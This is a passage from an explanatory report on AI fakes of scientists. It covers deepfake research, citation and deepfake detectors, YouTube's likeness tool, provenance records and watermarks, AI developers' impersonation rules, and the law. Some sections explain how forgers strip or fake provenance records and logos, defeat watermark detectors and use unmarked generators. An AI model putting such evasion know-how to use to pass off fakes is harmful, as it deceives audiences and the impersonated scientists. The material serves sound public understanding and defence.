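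The damage to reputation may carry over more directly. If supporters lose the most respect, a fake video of a doctor would do the most harm among the doctor's own patients, and many of Shaw's patients saw the video of him. The politicians' reputations recovered within days, but participants saw the fake only once or twice during the experiment. In the American sample, a second viewing made the damage worse, so a doctor whose fake keeps returning under new account names might not recover so quickly.

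### The liar's dividend

People can also exploit the existence of fakes by claiming that a genuine recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage in 2019.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals, and some also read such a denial from the politician. The false denials won politicians more support than silence or an apology did, among voters of different parties. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective when people saw video of the politician's words. A fact-check could remove the benefit, and the denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

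That finding was reassuring about video, but the experiments predate the most convincing video generators, and viewers who know how good fakes have become may be more willing to believe a denial. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a false warning can reduce the influence of genuine footage. When they told participants that the real video of Carter was a deepfake, his average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who saw no warning. In their experiment with the influencer, the same false warning had a smaller, statistically non-significant effect.

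Audiences sometimes dismiss genuine material as AI-made without being told that it is. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of social media in Sudan, describes people doing this because they did not want the material to be true. Its authors inferred what people believed from their comments, and acknowledge this as a weakness. But the same thing could easily happen in a scientific dispute. A researcher caught on camera admitting doubts about her results could claim the footage was AI-made, and campaigners could say the same of a real warning from a scientist they dislike.

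Unlike politicians in a scandal, scientists usually want people to believe their genuine statements, so they can confirm a disputed recording or repeat what they said. The late Michael Mosley, however, cannot disown the fakes of him or vouch for his real programmes.

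## Can software detect a fabrication, or prove what a scientist really said?

Reference checkers can compare a citation with published records, but no database lists everything a scientist has said on camera. For video, developers have instead tried to recognise synthetic images, to find a particular person's face among new uploads, and to attach a record or a hidden signal to a file when someone makes it.

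### Three questions about a reference

Someone checking a reference needs to know whether the source exists, whether the named person wrote or said it, and whether it supports the claim. A database lookup usually settles whether the source exists. It would have shown that the study the *Make America Healthy Again* report credited to Katherine Keyes did not exist.

A database lists the author names that the publisher supplied, so a lookup can catch a real paper cited with the wrong authors. However, a journal falsely published an article under Diomidis Spinellis's name with a valid DOI, and a lookup would have shown him as its author.

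Someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim. Looking up the citations would not have caught the problems that Zeke Hausfather and Ben Santer found in the US Energy Department's climate report, because their cited papers were genuine.

### How accurate are reference checkers?

*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical design. The program splits a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, then searches for the closest match in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, and in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. An LLM compares the reference with the record and gives a score from 0 to 10, which the program converts into one of three verdicts: correct, a real paper with some wrong details, or no matching paper. Because the LLM is given the retrieved record, it does not have to rely on its training.

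To test CiteCheck, the researchers took 982 genuine physics references and had an LLM corrupt some details in 300 of them and turn another 326 into references to nonexistent papers. CiteCheck gave the right verdict for 88.9% of the references held back for the final test, 5.7 percentage points better than the best general-purpose LLM that had seen worked examples. The test was easy in some respects, because the references all had the same format and 85% of the originals led to arXiv, which the indexes cover well.

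Citation checkers do worse on whole documents. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) manually checked 104 references from three scholarly documents, found problems in 33, and then ran five checkers on the same references.

| Checker | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
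| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references, which an author would then have to check by hand. Badalova and Mayr blame errors in extracting references from PDF files, gaps in the databases and limits on how often a program may query them. The test was small, and its 33 problems included wrong DOIs and outdated publication details as well as invented papers. HalRef accepts only a ready-made list of references or PDFs in one conference's format.

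Lookup worked much better in *GhostCite*, which hand-checked 400 references that its lookup had accepted and 400 that it had rejected. All the accepted ones were real, and 392 of the rejected ones were invalid. The other eight were mostly poorly indexed works or sources that were not papers. One likely reason for the better results is that LLMs had written these references in a fixed format, so there was no PDF to misread. Also, about half of the references were invalid, so any rejection was likely to be right.

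A person still has to decide what to do about a flagged reference. Sakai and colleagues searched first for any link or identifier in the reference, then for its title. They called it invented only if they found no such paper, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. That is a fair standard for accusing someone, but it misses some errors, such as when an LLM cites a real paper and replaces only the co-authors.

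### Checking a quotation

If a source is available as text, a program can easily check a quotation by searching for the exact words. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies this to LLM answers to clinical questions. A simple program first tests whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited source, and an LLM then judges whether the quotation supports the claim. The first test uses no AI and gives the same result every time. It would have caught the false quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh's blog and Lisa Feldman Barrett's book.

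A failed search for a quotation shows only that the words are not in the source searched. A search of the book that Rosenbaum cited would not have found Meredith Broussard's words, but she had said them on the radio. Biharprabha gave no source for its quotation from Emily Bender, so there was nothing to search, and Bender's denial was the best evidence available.

### Does the source support the claim?

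*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example of a misattributed citation. A text states that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function in calculus, is a finite sum, and cites an online textbook. The link works and leads to a page about Taylor series, but that page defines the series as an infinite sum.

In the same study, six LLMs judged such citations. They always agreed on whether a link worked, but they disagreed in 263 decisions about whether a source was relevant and in 115 about whether it supported the claim. Many of the disagreements over relevance involved sources like the calculus page, which were on the right subject but contradicted the claim. The study found no clear difference in accuracy among the eight models it compared on factual support, so paying for the most expensive one may not help much.

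*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) tested eight models on sorting citations into nine kinds of error. The models' mistakes were concentrated in the kinds that require understanding what a text means, and extended reasoning helped most with those. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that checking legal citations is difficult even when the program already has the right document, because a case on the same subject may not support the point it is cited for.

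Models do better when asked for particular facts. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86 to 98% accuracy. Fan and colleagues' automated judge, which assessed whether a source supported a claim, disagreed with human annotators on about one claim in eight. An editor could use such a program to choose which references to read first, but it would be unwise to treat the rest as checked.

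### What deepfake detectors look for

A deepfake detector is a model trained on genuine and fake videos to score how likely a new video is to be fake. Some detectors examine single frames for traces such as a badly blended face or unnatural regularities in the fine detail, then average the frames' scores. Others also examine changes between frames, where a synthetic mouth may flicker slightly. Nvidia's video detector, released in summer 2026, uses statistical traces of this kind and scores each frame as well as the whole video. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, had mixed results with the demonstration version.

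The traces a detector looks for depend on the software that made the fake. A detector trained on face swaps learns the traces that face-swapping software leaves, and a newer generator that draws the whole scene may leave different ones. Reposting also compresses and resizes videos, which damages the fine detail.

According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), freely available detectors lost about half of their score on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of fakes that people had shared on social media, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on it. Those fakes date from 2024, and generators have improved considerably since.

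*DF26*, the 2026 collection that volunteers also found hard, contains 271 genuine clips of people speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience, and 2,420 synthetic clips from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. The researchers ran nine detectors on it, all trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations. They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so 50% is no better than guessing. On an earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces, the nine scored between 75.6% and 94.3%. On *DF26* they scored between 44.0% and 69.7%, and the detector that had scored 94.3% fell to 49.8%.

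Training a detector on newer fakes helps only sometimes. The researchers retrained the best detector separately on clips from each of three recent generators, then tested it on different kinds of scene. Clips from one generator raised the average score from 76.0% to 82.3%. The detector then scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators but did not improve on the fourth. Clips from the second generator made almost no difference, and clips from the third lowered the average. A company that sells detection would have to keep collecting new fakes and would always be somewhat behind.

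Detectors and people also make different mistakes. Volunteers recognised as fake only 25.2% of the clips that one generator had made from a still image, about the same rate at which they mistook genuine clips for fakes. Three of the detectors scored around 80% on the same generator. Software can therefore find traces that people miss, so it is worth using even though its overall record is poor.

*DF26* is only indirect evidence about the fake doctors on TikTok, because its clips are silent and entirely synthetic, whereas many of those videos have sound and are built on real footage. The nine detectors also come from academic research, and commercial ones may do better. But *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that earlier tests on fakes in circulation found accuracy well below what vendors advertise.

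Sometimes it is unclear whether a video should count as fake. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), a test of detectors on political deepfakes, gives the example of a genuine news broadcast that shows a deepfake in order to report on it. The altered video of David Taylor-Robinson's lecture is a harder case, since the room, the slides and most of his image were real. A detector that averages its scores over the whole picture could easily rate it as mostly genuine.

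### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector much better than these would raise mostly false alarms if fakes were rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. It catches 90 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine videos, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are right. If the platform removed every flagged video, it would delete more than five genuine videos for each fake.

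The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common fakes are, as the table shows for the same detector.

| Fakes among 10,000 videos | Fakes caught | Genuine videos flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The bottom row may be closer to reality in some places. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports that Hany Farid, a leading deepfake expert, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Fake videos of named scientists are surely a much smaller share of uploads, though nobody has measured it.

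A detector is therefore more useful when someone already has a reason to suspect a video. If a hospital professor's patients report a video of her selling a slimming remedy, it is already likely to be fake, and an alarm from the detector is good further evidence. To screen every upload, the detector would need a far lower rate of false alarms. In the example with 100 fakes, nine alarms in ten would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one genuine video in 1,000.

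### Finding a scientist's face in new uploads

YouTube's likeness detection looks for videos showing the face of someone who has signed up, and that person then judges whether each video is genuine. This avoids much of the problem of false alarms, because a scientist knows whether she recommended a probiotic.

To enrol, according to YouTube, people must be over 18 and own or manage a channel. They submit a government-issued identity document and a short video of their face, and approval can take up to five days. The software turns the video into a template, a mathematical description of the face, and compares it once with each new upload. It lists possible matches for the enrolled person, who can ask YouTube to remove a video as a breach of privacy, file a copyright claim if it reuses their footage, or leave it up. The list can include genuine clips, which YouTube will not remove on privacy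 grounds. When deciding on privacy requests, YouTube also considers factors such as whether a video is parody or satire.

YouTube first tested the tool with well-known creators, then opened it to those who earn money through its partner programme. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists. Most scientists could not use it until May, when YouTube opened it to all adult creators. Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators* reported that, according to a spokesperson, anybody can use it. However, it is not available in every country.

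Since August 2026, an enrolled person has also been able to make a claim that blocks a video completely (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). The uploader can dispute the claim by arguing that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it with AI, or that the person does not appear in it. Labelling the video as AI-generated is not a defence. The channel that impersonated Avi Loeb would have struggled to make any of these arguments, and a block could have come much sooner than the removal, which took dozens of complaints from his fans.

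Creators flagged relatively few videos for removal in the tool's first year, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), and a YouTube executive called most matches "fairly benign". But these creators were mainly professional YouTubers, who may welcome extra publicity, and a doctor whose face is used to sell a fake diabetes cure is unlikely to feel the same way.

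The tool's ability to detect cloned voices is less clear. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported in September that YouTube had added voice matching as an extra layer to improve its matches, but Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, described voice as still to come. On 4 December, YouTube began offering musicians a tool that finds AI imitations of their singing, as Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, but this will not help a physicist whose speaking voice has been cloned.

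Likeness detection covers only YouTube videos uploaded after a person enrols. TikTok was testing a similar tool in July 2026 (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). Someone who wants protection on every platform may have to give several companies her identity papers and a scan of her face. YouTube keeps the face template for up to three years after she last signs in, unless she turns the tool off. The tool cannot help against an invented doctor, who has no real face to enrol. Dead people cannot record the video required for enrolment, so the tool offers no obvious protection against new fakes of Michael Mosley.

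### How a signed record works

A genuine recording can carry a provenance record, which is signed data stating where the file came from and how it has been edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include news organisations, AI developers, social media platforms and academic publishers. Its records are also called Content Credentials.

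Suppose a university films a lecture with equipment that supports the standard. The software writes a list of statements about the file, such as when the recording was made and which program edited it. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the content. It then signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a number that only the signer holds, and normally stores the result inside the video file.

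When someone opens the file in a program that supports the standard, the program recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also uses the signer's public key to confirm that the matching private key made the signature, and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a trusted time-stamp lets people check the signature indefinitely because it shows that the signer's credentials were valid at the time of signing.

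If all this succeeds, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed content since. C2PA acknowledges that a record cannot show whether the content is true. For example, a signing camera pointed at a screen playing a deepfake would produce a valid record for its footage of the deepfake.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weaker still, because the hash does not cover the whole file and someone can alter the uncovered parts without causing a warning. It adds that some advocates have promised more than the standard delivers, which could lead the public to trust it too much.

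The record is also easy to remove. Some social media sites delete it during upload, and a screenshot does not include it, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out. A forger can also paste the Content Credentials logo onto a video that has no record, which would fool a viewer who knows the logo but does not check for the record.

### How a watermark differs

A watermark is a machine-readable signal in the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes the pixels of an image or video, or the frequencies of a sound, in ways that people cannot perceive but matching software can detect. A watermark can survive a screenshot that would destroy a signed record, but it holds little information, and a detector can only estimate whether it is present. Watermarks and signed records work well together because a watermark can include a pointer to a copy of the full record stored elsewhere.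 OpenAI adopted both for its images in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*.

In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for the SynthID watermark (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognises output from tools by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites a DeepMind test of a version of the image watermark for outside partners. The detector found 99.72% of marked images even after the most damaging alterations tested, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. That false alarm rate would be low enough to screen uploads in the example above, but the detector would catch only fakes that carry the mark.

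A forger can use a generator that does not add a mark, such as a free model that anyone can run and modify on their own computer, or try to damage the mark in a file that has one. The EBU saw SynthID fail on a photograph of a screen, and cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for six of thirteen AI companies and reported that it had fooled all but one. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a small change may never have had a detectable mark, which could matter for a real lecture in which only the mouth is synthetic.

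Visible marks are easier still to remove. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google lets users remove them from its AI content, though the invisible mark stays. Forgers can also add visible marks. In 2025 Indicator described a website that puts the logo of OpenAI's video app Sora on any video. A scientist's opponents could use it to make a genuine lecture look fake, and so could a scientist who regretted a remark in the lecture.

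Platforms also miss marks that are present. For an audit published in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some of Meta's images, which carry a different kind of metadata. Part of the problem is therefore that companies have not agreed on which signals to read, which they could fix without new technology.

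### Why a missing record proves nothing

A video without a record may be fake, or it may be a genuine lecture that a university filmed with an old camera or whose record a social media site deleted. A video without a watermark may come from a camera or from a generator that adds no mark. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without a record is "Maybe". The coalition does not want unsigned material to become second class.

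*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a missing record could count as evidence only if every genuine file had one and every site preserved it. Until then, distrusting unsigned videos would mostly cast suspicion on honest people, particularly those with older equipment.

Signing a lecture doesn't stop anyone from making a fake of it. A forger can alter a downloaded copy and save the result as a new file without the signed record. The original still passes every check, but someone who sees only the fake on TikTok has nothing to compare it with. If the forger left the old record in the file, the hash would no longer match, and a program that checked it would show a warning. A forger could also sign the fake under an unfamiliar name, and the record would correctly identify that signer.

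The signature is more useful after a dispute begins. A reporter who doubts a clip can ask the university for the signed original and check whether the scientist mentioned menopause. A signed original also makes it harder to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake.

### What a scientist or university could sign or archive

C2PA's core standard identifies the hardware or software that signed a file but omits the people involved to protect their privacy. An extension called *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organisation add their own signature to a statement about a specific file. A university could use it to confirm that a video is its recording of a professor's lecture. The standard is free to use, but the university would have to keep its signing key safe. A deepfake signed with a stolen key would look better authenticated than most genuine lectures, which have no such signature.

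An ordinary archive would probably do more good for less effort. If a university kept complete recordings of its public lectures on its own website, with transcripts, a journalist could search the text for a disputed sentence and watch the passage in context. The word-for-word test for quotations requires such transcripts, and the archive would work whether or not TikTok preserves metadata. It would give forgers more footage, but Taylor-Robinson's case suggests they already find enough.

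Scientists could also keep a page on their university's website that lists their real accounts and any products they endorse, though most would have no products to list. Michio Kaku's website did something similar by giving his actual view of 3I/ATLAS. A patient who saw her doctor selling a supplement could check the page in a minute if she thought to look.

No archive can prove that a scientist never said something, because people also speak in corridors, on podcasts and at conferences that nobody records officially. If a researcher announced that only signed recordings counted as her own words, she would have a simple defence against deepfakes, but she could also disown anything embarrassing that she really said outside those recordings.

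## What do developers' rules and the law now say about imitating a named scientist?

The large AI developers all forbid users to impersonate real people deceptively. None of them bans simply using a person's name, so a student can ask a chatbot to explain black holes in the manner of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Using a name is rarely illegal by itself either. In the United States, legality usually depends on whether someone used the name to sell something or damaged the person's reputation, while newer European rules focus on realistic copies of faces and voices.

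### What the companies ban

Anthropic's rules come closest to describing a false quotation. Its *Usage Policy*, in a version that took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, bars users from impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". A made-up sentence credited to an oceanographer or a paper published under someone else's name would break that rule. The same clause bans fake personas, which covers invented doctors. It allows parody, satire and fiction if the user clearly discloses them, so a joke interview with Brian Cox about aliens would need a label.

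A neighbouring clause bans false or misleading information on medical, health and science issues, with no reference to the user's purpose. Read literally, it covers a civil servant who, in good faith, pastes a study invented by an AI into a report, though Anthropic presumably does not close accounts for that kind of mistake.

Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review any recommendation about a patient's diagnosis or treatment before the patient receives it, and the patient must know that AI helped produce it. A company that used Claude to answer heart patients in the name of a living cardiologist would have to meet both requirements, even if the cardiologist consented. General education on sleep or nutrition is exempt, so a fake doctor giving general information about sleep might not have to meet them, but the ban on impersonation would still apply.

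OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, list impersonation beside fraud and spam without defining it. They also ban using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", even if the user does not intend to fool anyone. OpenAI gives images and voices as examples of a likeness, and the term probably does not cover a quotation alone. A false quotation would therefore have to count as deceit, defamation or impersonation to break the rules.

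Google's rules depend more on the user's intent. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) bans users from impersonating an individual, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure if they mean to deceive. It also bans misleading claims of expertise in health and other sensitive areas, but only if the user means to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, so a museum could probably offer visitors a labelled imitation of Marie Curie.

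People can use a Google form to complain if another user has put their likeness into an AI image or video with the Gemini app. The form accepts no other complaints, so Emily Bender could not have used it when Gemini made up a quotation from her.

xAI, the company behind Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, bans "Deceptively impersonating a real person" and also bans fabricating credentials, signatures and endorsements. Anthropic mentions fabricated endorsements too, but only in its rules on elections, where they concern candidates, officials and similar figures. SpaceXSI also forbids portraying a person "in a false light", a term from American privacy law for a seriously offensive false impression that need not be defamatory.

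Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers downloadable models released in 2025, prohibits "Impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right", as the Llama 3 rules did. This ban is in a list of ways to deceive people intentionally, so a user who labelled the imitation as one could argue that the clause does not apply. Meta cannot see what people do with copies of Llama on their own computers.

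Meta has stricter rules for AI Studio, its tool for making chat characters. Users may not make a character of a real person without consent, or of anyone who died within the past 100 years, according to ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus*. The 100-year limit allows characters of Charles Darwin but rules out those of Carl Sagan until 2096.

The table compares the general rules of these five companies.

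| Company | Does misleading people matter? | Does consent matter? | Satire and fiction | People who have died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes; for a likeness, possible confusion is enough | Yes, for a likeness | No written exception | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Yes | Not in the impersonation rule | Allowed if clearly disclosed | Not mentioned |
| Google | Yes, and the user must intend it | Not in the impersonation rule | Artistic exceptions possible | Covered |
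| Meta (Llama) | Yes | Yes | No exception in the clause | Not mentioned |
| SpaceXSI | Yes | Not in the impersonation rule | No written exception | Not mentioned |

ElevenLabs, which sells voice clones, relies more on software. Its *What are No-Go Voices?* explains that the company's terms prohibit impersonation and that a safeguard blocks clones resembling the voices of "prominent public figures". The company also requires a technical check before it makes a professional-grade clone. Its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October, treats an attempt to break the rules as a breach and links to a form for people whose voices have been used without their consent.

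A list of prominent voices might include Michio Kaku's but is unlikely to include David Taylor-Robinson's. He and most other scientists would depend on the check, since recordings of them are easy to find. A journalist who cloned his own voice with the professional tool in 2024 had to upload a little over ten minutes of speech, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*, and many university lectures last an hour.

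All these rules are terms between a company and its users, so a scientist who has been impersonated can complain but probably cannot enforce them. The rules also govern what users do, so they do little about a model that invents a quotation nobody asked for, as in the case of Steven Rosenbaum, who did not set out to impersonate Kara Swisher.

### Are the rules enforced?

The published tests have mostly involved celebrities, and the results were poor. ARPU reports that in early 2025 NBC News found about two dozen characters on Meta's services that broke the AI Studio rules, although Meta said it reviewed characters before release.

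Later that year Reuters found chatbots on Meta's platforms that presented themselves as Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities. According to HotHardware's *Meta Allegedly Made Flirty AI Chatbots Of Taylor Swift & Other Celebs*, some made sexual advances and produced photorealistic intimate pictures. A Meta spokesman admitted that the company had failed to enforce its rules on images. He said that celebrity characters were allowed but should have been labeled, a looser standard than requiring the celebrity's consent.

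Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning services in 2025. Four, including ElevenLabs, let researchers clone a voice from a recording after they ticked a box confirming they had the right to do so. The test did not involve ElevenLabs' professional clones, which require the technical check, but a forger needs only a voice good enough for a TikTok video.

In early 2026, after xAI had responded to complaints about sexual images made with Grok, the Associated Press found that a user in California with a free account could still make images of people without their consent, according to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review.

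Nobody seems to have published a test of whether these companies would stop a user from faking a little-known scientist's endorsement of a supplement. Such a request is harder to catch than one for a sexual image or a famous face, because the system would have to recognise the scientist and detect that she had not agreed, and an advertisement script in a doctor's name looks the same whether or not the doctor commissioned it.

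### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 the writing-software company Grammarly launched Expert Review, a tool that used an LLM to comment on paying users' writing. The comments were "inspired by" named people, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the novelist Stephen King, Sagan and much less famous academics. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that none of them appear to have given permission.

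Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, at first defended the tool. thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes the company as saying that the experts appeared "because their published works are publicly available" and that the mentions were "for educational purposes only".

Tyson's books are public and anyone may summarise them, but they don't show what he would change in a stranger's essay. Most users would have understood that Tyson was not reading their work, since the tool presented its comments as AI-generated and only inspired by him. Still, Grammarly had little reason to attach his name unless it made users trust the advice more. Its product gave advice in a named expert's voice, although the company could not know whether Tyson would agree with any particular comment.

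On 11 March 2026 Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist who founded the news organisation The Markup, sued Superhuman in federal court in New York. She had learned from another journalist's reporting that the tool used her name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). She wants to represent the other people whose names it used, and Top Class Actions (2026) reports that she says there are hundreds of them.

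The complaint alleges that Superhuman used these people's published work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give", as *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors for ‘Expert Review’* reports. The company withdrew the tool the same day and admitted that it "fell short", according to The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit*.

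FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026) notes that Angwin does not ask for a specific sum but claims that the group's total damages exceed $5 million. That figure is the minimum for most class actions of this kind in federal court, so it reveals little about what she expects to win.

The court had apparently not ruled on Angwin's claims by early December 2026. It would also have to decide whether one case can cover everyone named, which may be difficult because the tool used the names of living and dead people from many places. Superhuman could argue that it was discussing authors' published ideas, as a writing handbook does. Angwin can answer that a handbook does not present new advice under an author's name and sell it by subscription.

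### When someone uses a name or face to sell

In *Mimetic AI Systems*, Bukingolts treats the imitation of people's words, voices, bodies and artistic styles as one problem. American law handles these separately and gives people no general federal right to control the use of their identity. Many states, however, recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object to commercial use of their identity.

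New York's version, sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, prohibits using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The person does not have to be famous, so a local doctor could sue over a fake supplement advertisement, as could an obscure academic whose name Expert Review used to attract subscribers. News reporting is largely exempt, so a false quotation in an ordinary article would seldom violate the law, though the same words in an advertisement could.

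The law can apply to AI voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, to proceed with claims under these sections against Lovo, a company they accused of selling clones of their voices. The judge dismissed their claim of false association under federal trademark law. False association claims usually depend on whether the public recognises the person, so they are more useful to Tyson than to a hospital consultant.

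Section 3344 of California's Civil Code prohibits knowingly using a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. A successful claimant gets at least $750, plus any profits from the use. The statute also protects people who are not famous, but it may not cover imitations of a voice. In 1988 an appeals court held that Ford had wronged the singer Bette Midler by hiring someone to imitate her in a commercial, but it relied on judge-made law that protects widely known voices, because the statute covered only a person's actual voice. A little-known scientist might have to litigate whether a clone made from real recordings counts as their actual voice.

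California also protects a person's identity for 70 years after death if it had commercial value when they died. New York's protection lasts 40 years but covers only people who died after its law took effect in 2021, which excludes Sagan.

Taylor-Robinson lives in England, which has no right of publicity, but English law allows claims for false endorsement. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won one against a radio station that had doctored a photograph to show him holding a radio with its name on it. But he had to prove he had a substantial reputation that people would pay to use. A public health researcher would struggle to prove that, even if the fake were convincing.

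### False quotations and defamation

Defamation is the main legal remedy for a false quotation that isn't used to sell anything. In the United States, the scientist generally has to show that someone communicated a false statement of fact about her to others, that it harmed her reputation, and that the person who communicated it was at fault.

The leading American case on quotations involved Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who accused a *New Yorker* writer of inventing his most embarrassing remarks. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that changing someone's words, even deliberately, does not prove that the writer knowingly published a falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. It also recognised that a false quotation can harm the speaker by attributing a false fact to them or by making them look bad for having said it. A jury later rejected Masson's claims.

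By that standard, most of the false quotations in the AI debate are too bland to be defamatory. Emily Bell found hers embarrassing, but a court would probably require more than that. Lisa Feldman Barrett has a better argument that the quotations attributed to her changed her meaning, since they contradict her theory, but she would still have to show that they damaged her reputation. The video in which Jonathan Shaw appeared to insult doctors who prescribed metformin would be a much stronger case, because it made a diabetes specialist look reckless.

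To win a defamation case in the United States, a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, whereas a private person usually has to prove only carelessness. A scientist who joins a public controversy can count as a public figure on that subject. The climate scientist Michael Mann had to meet the stricter standard when he sued two writers in 2012 for accusing him of misconduct, and a jury did not find in his favour until 2024. A little-known glaciologist falsely quoted in a newspaper might have an easier case. Neither American nor English law allows a claim for defaming the dead.

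Suing the AI developer is harder. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist did not believe the claim or publish it. A state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and partly because Walters had suffered no damage. Other courts need not follow that decision, but a scientist whom a chatbot misquotes to a single user would face similar objections. She can sue a newspaper that prints the quotation.

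FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, points out that people shown in AI images may already be able to sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or misappropriation of their likeness. This weakens the case for new laws, but the existing claims have gaps, especially for videos that sell nothing and do not disgrace anyone. For example, they may not cover a fake video that only makes Avi Loeb sound too sure about aliens. He might be able to sue for false light in California, but New York does not allow that claim.

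### Bills on digital replicas

Congress has made the most progress on sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Loyola law review reports that the Senate has also unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Neither measure covers a non-sexual deepfake of a doctor selling probiotics.

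The NO FAKES Act, as its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, would give every individual a federal right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, whether or not the replicas were used to sell anything. Platforms would have to remove replicas after receiving a notice, and the right could last for up to 70 years after death. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody. It would cover the fake Loeb and new fakes of Michael Mosley, but not a written quotation, since a name in print is not a replica of a voice or face.

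Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 as an amendment to copyright law. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or other characteristics published without consent, and could seek compensation. The right would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. The proposal would protect ordinary people as well as celebrities, but like the American bill it would not cover false quotations.

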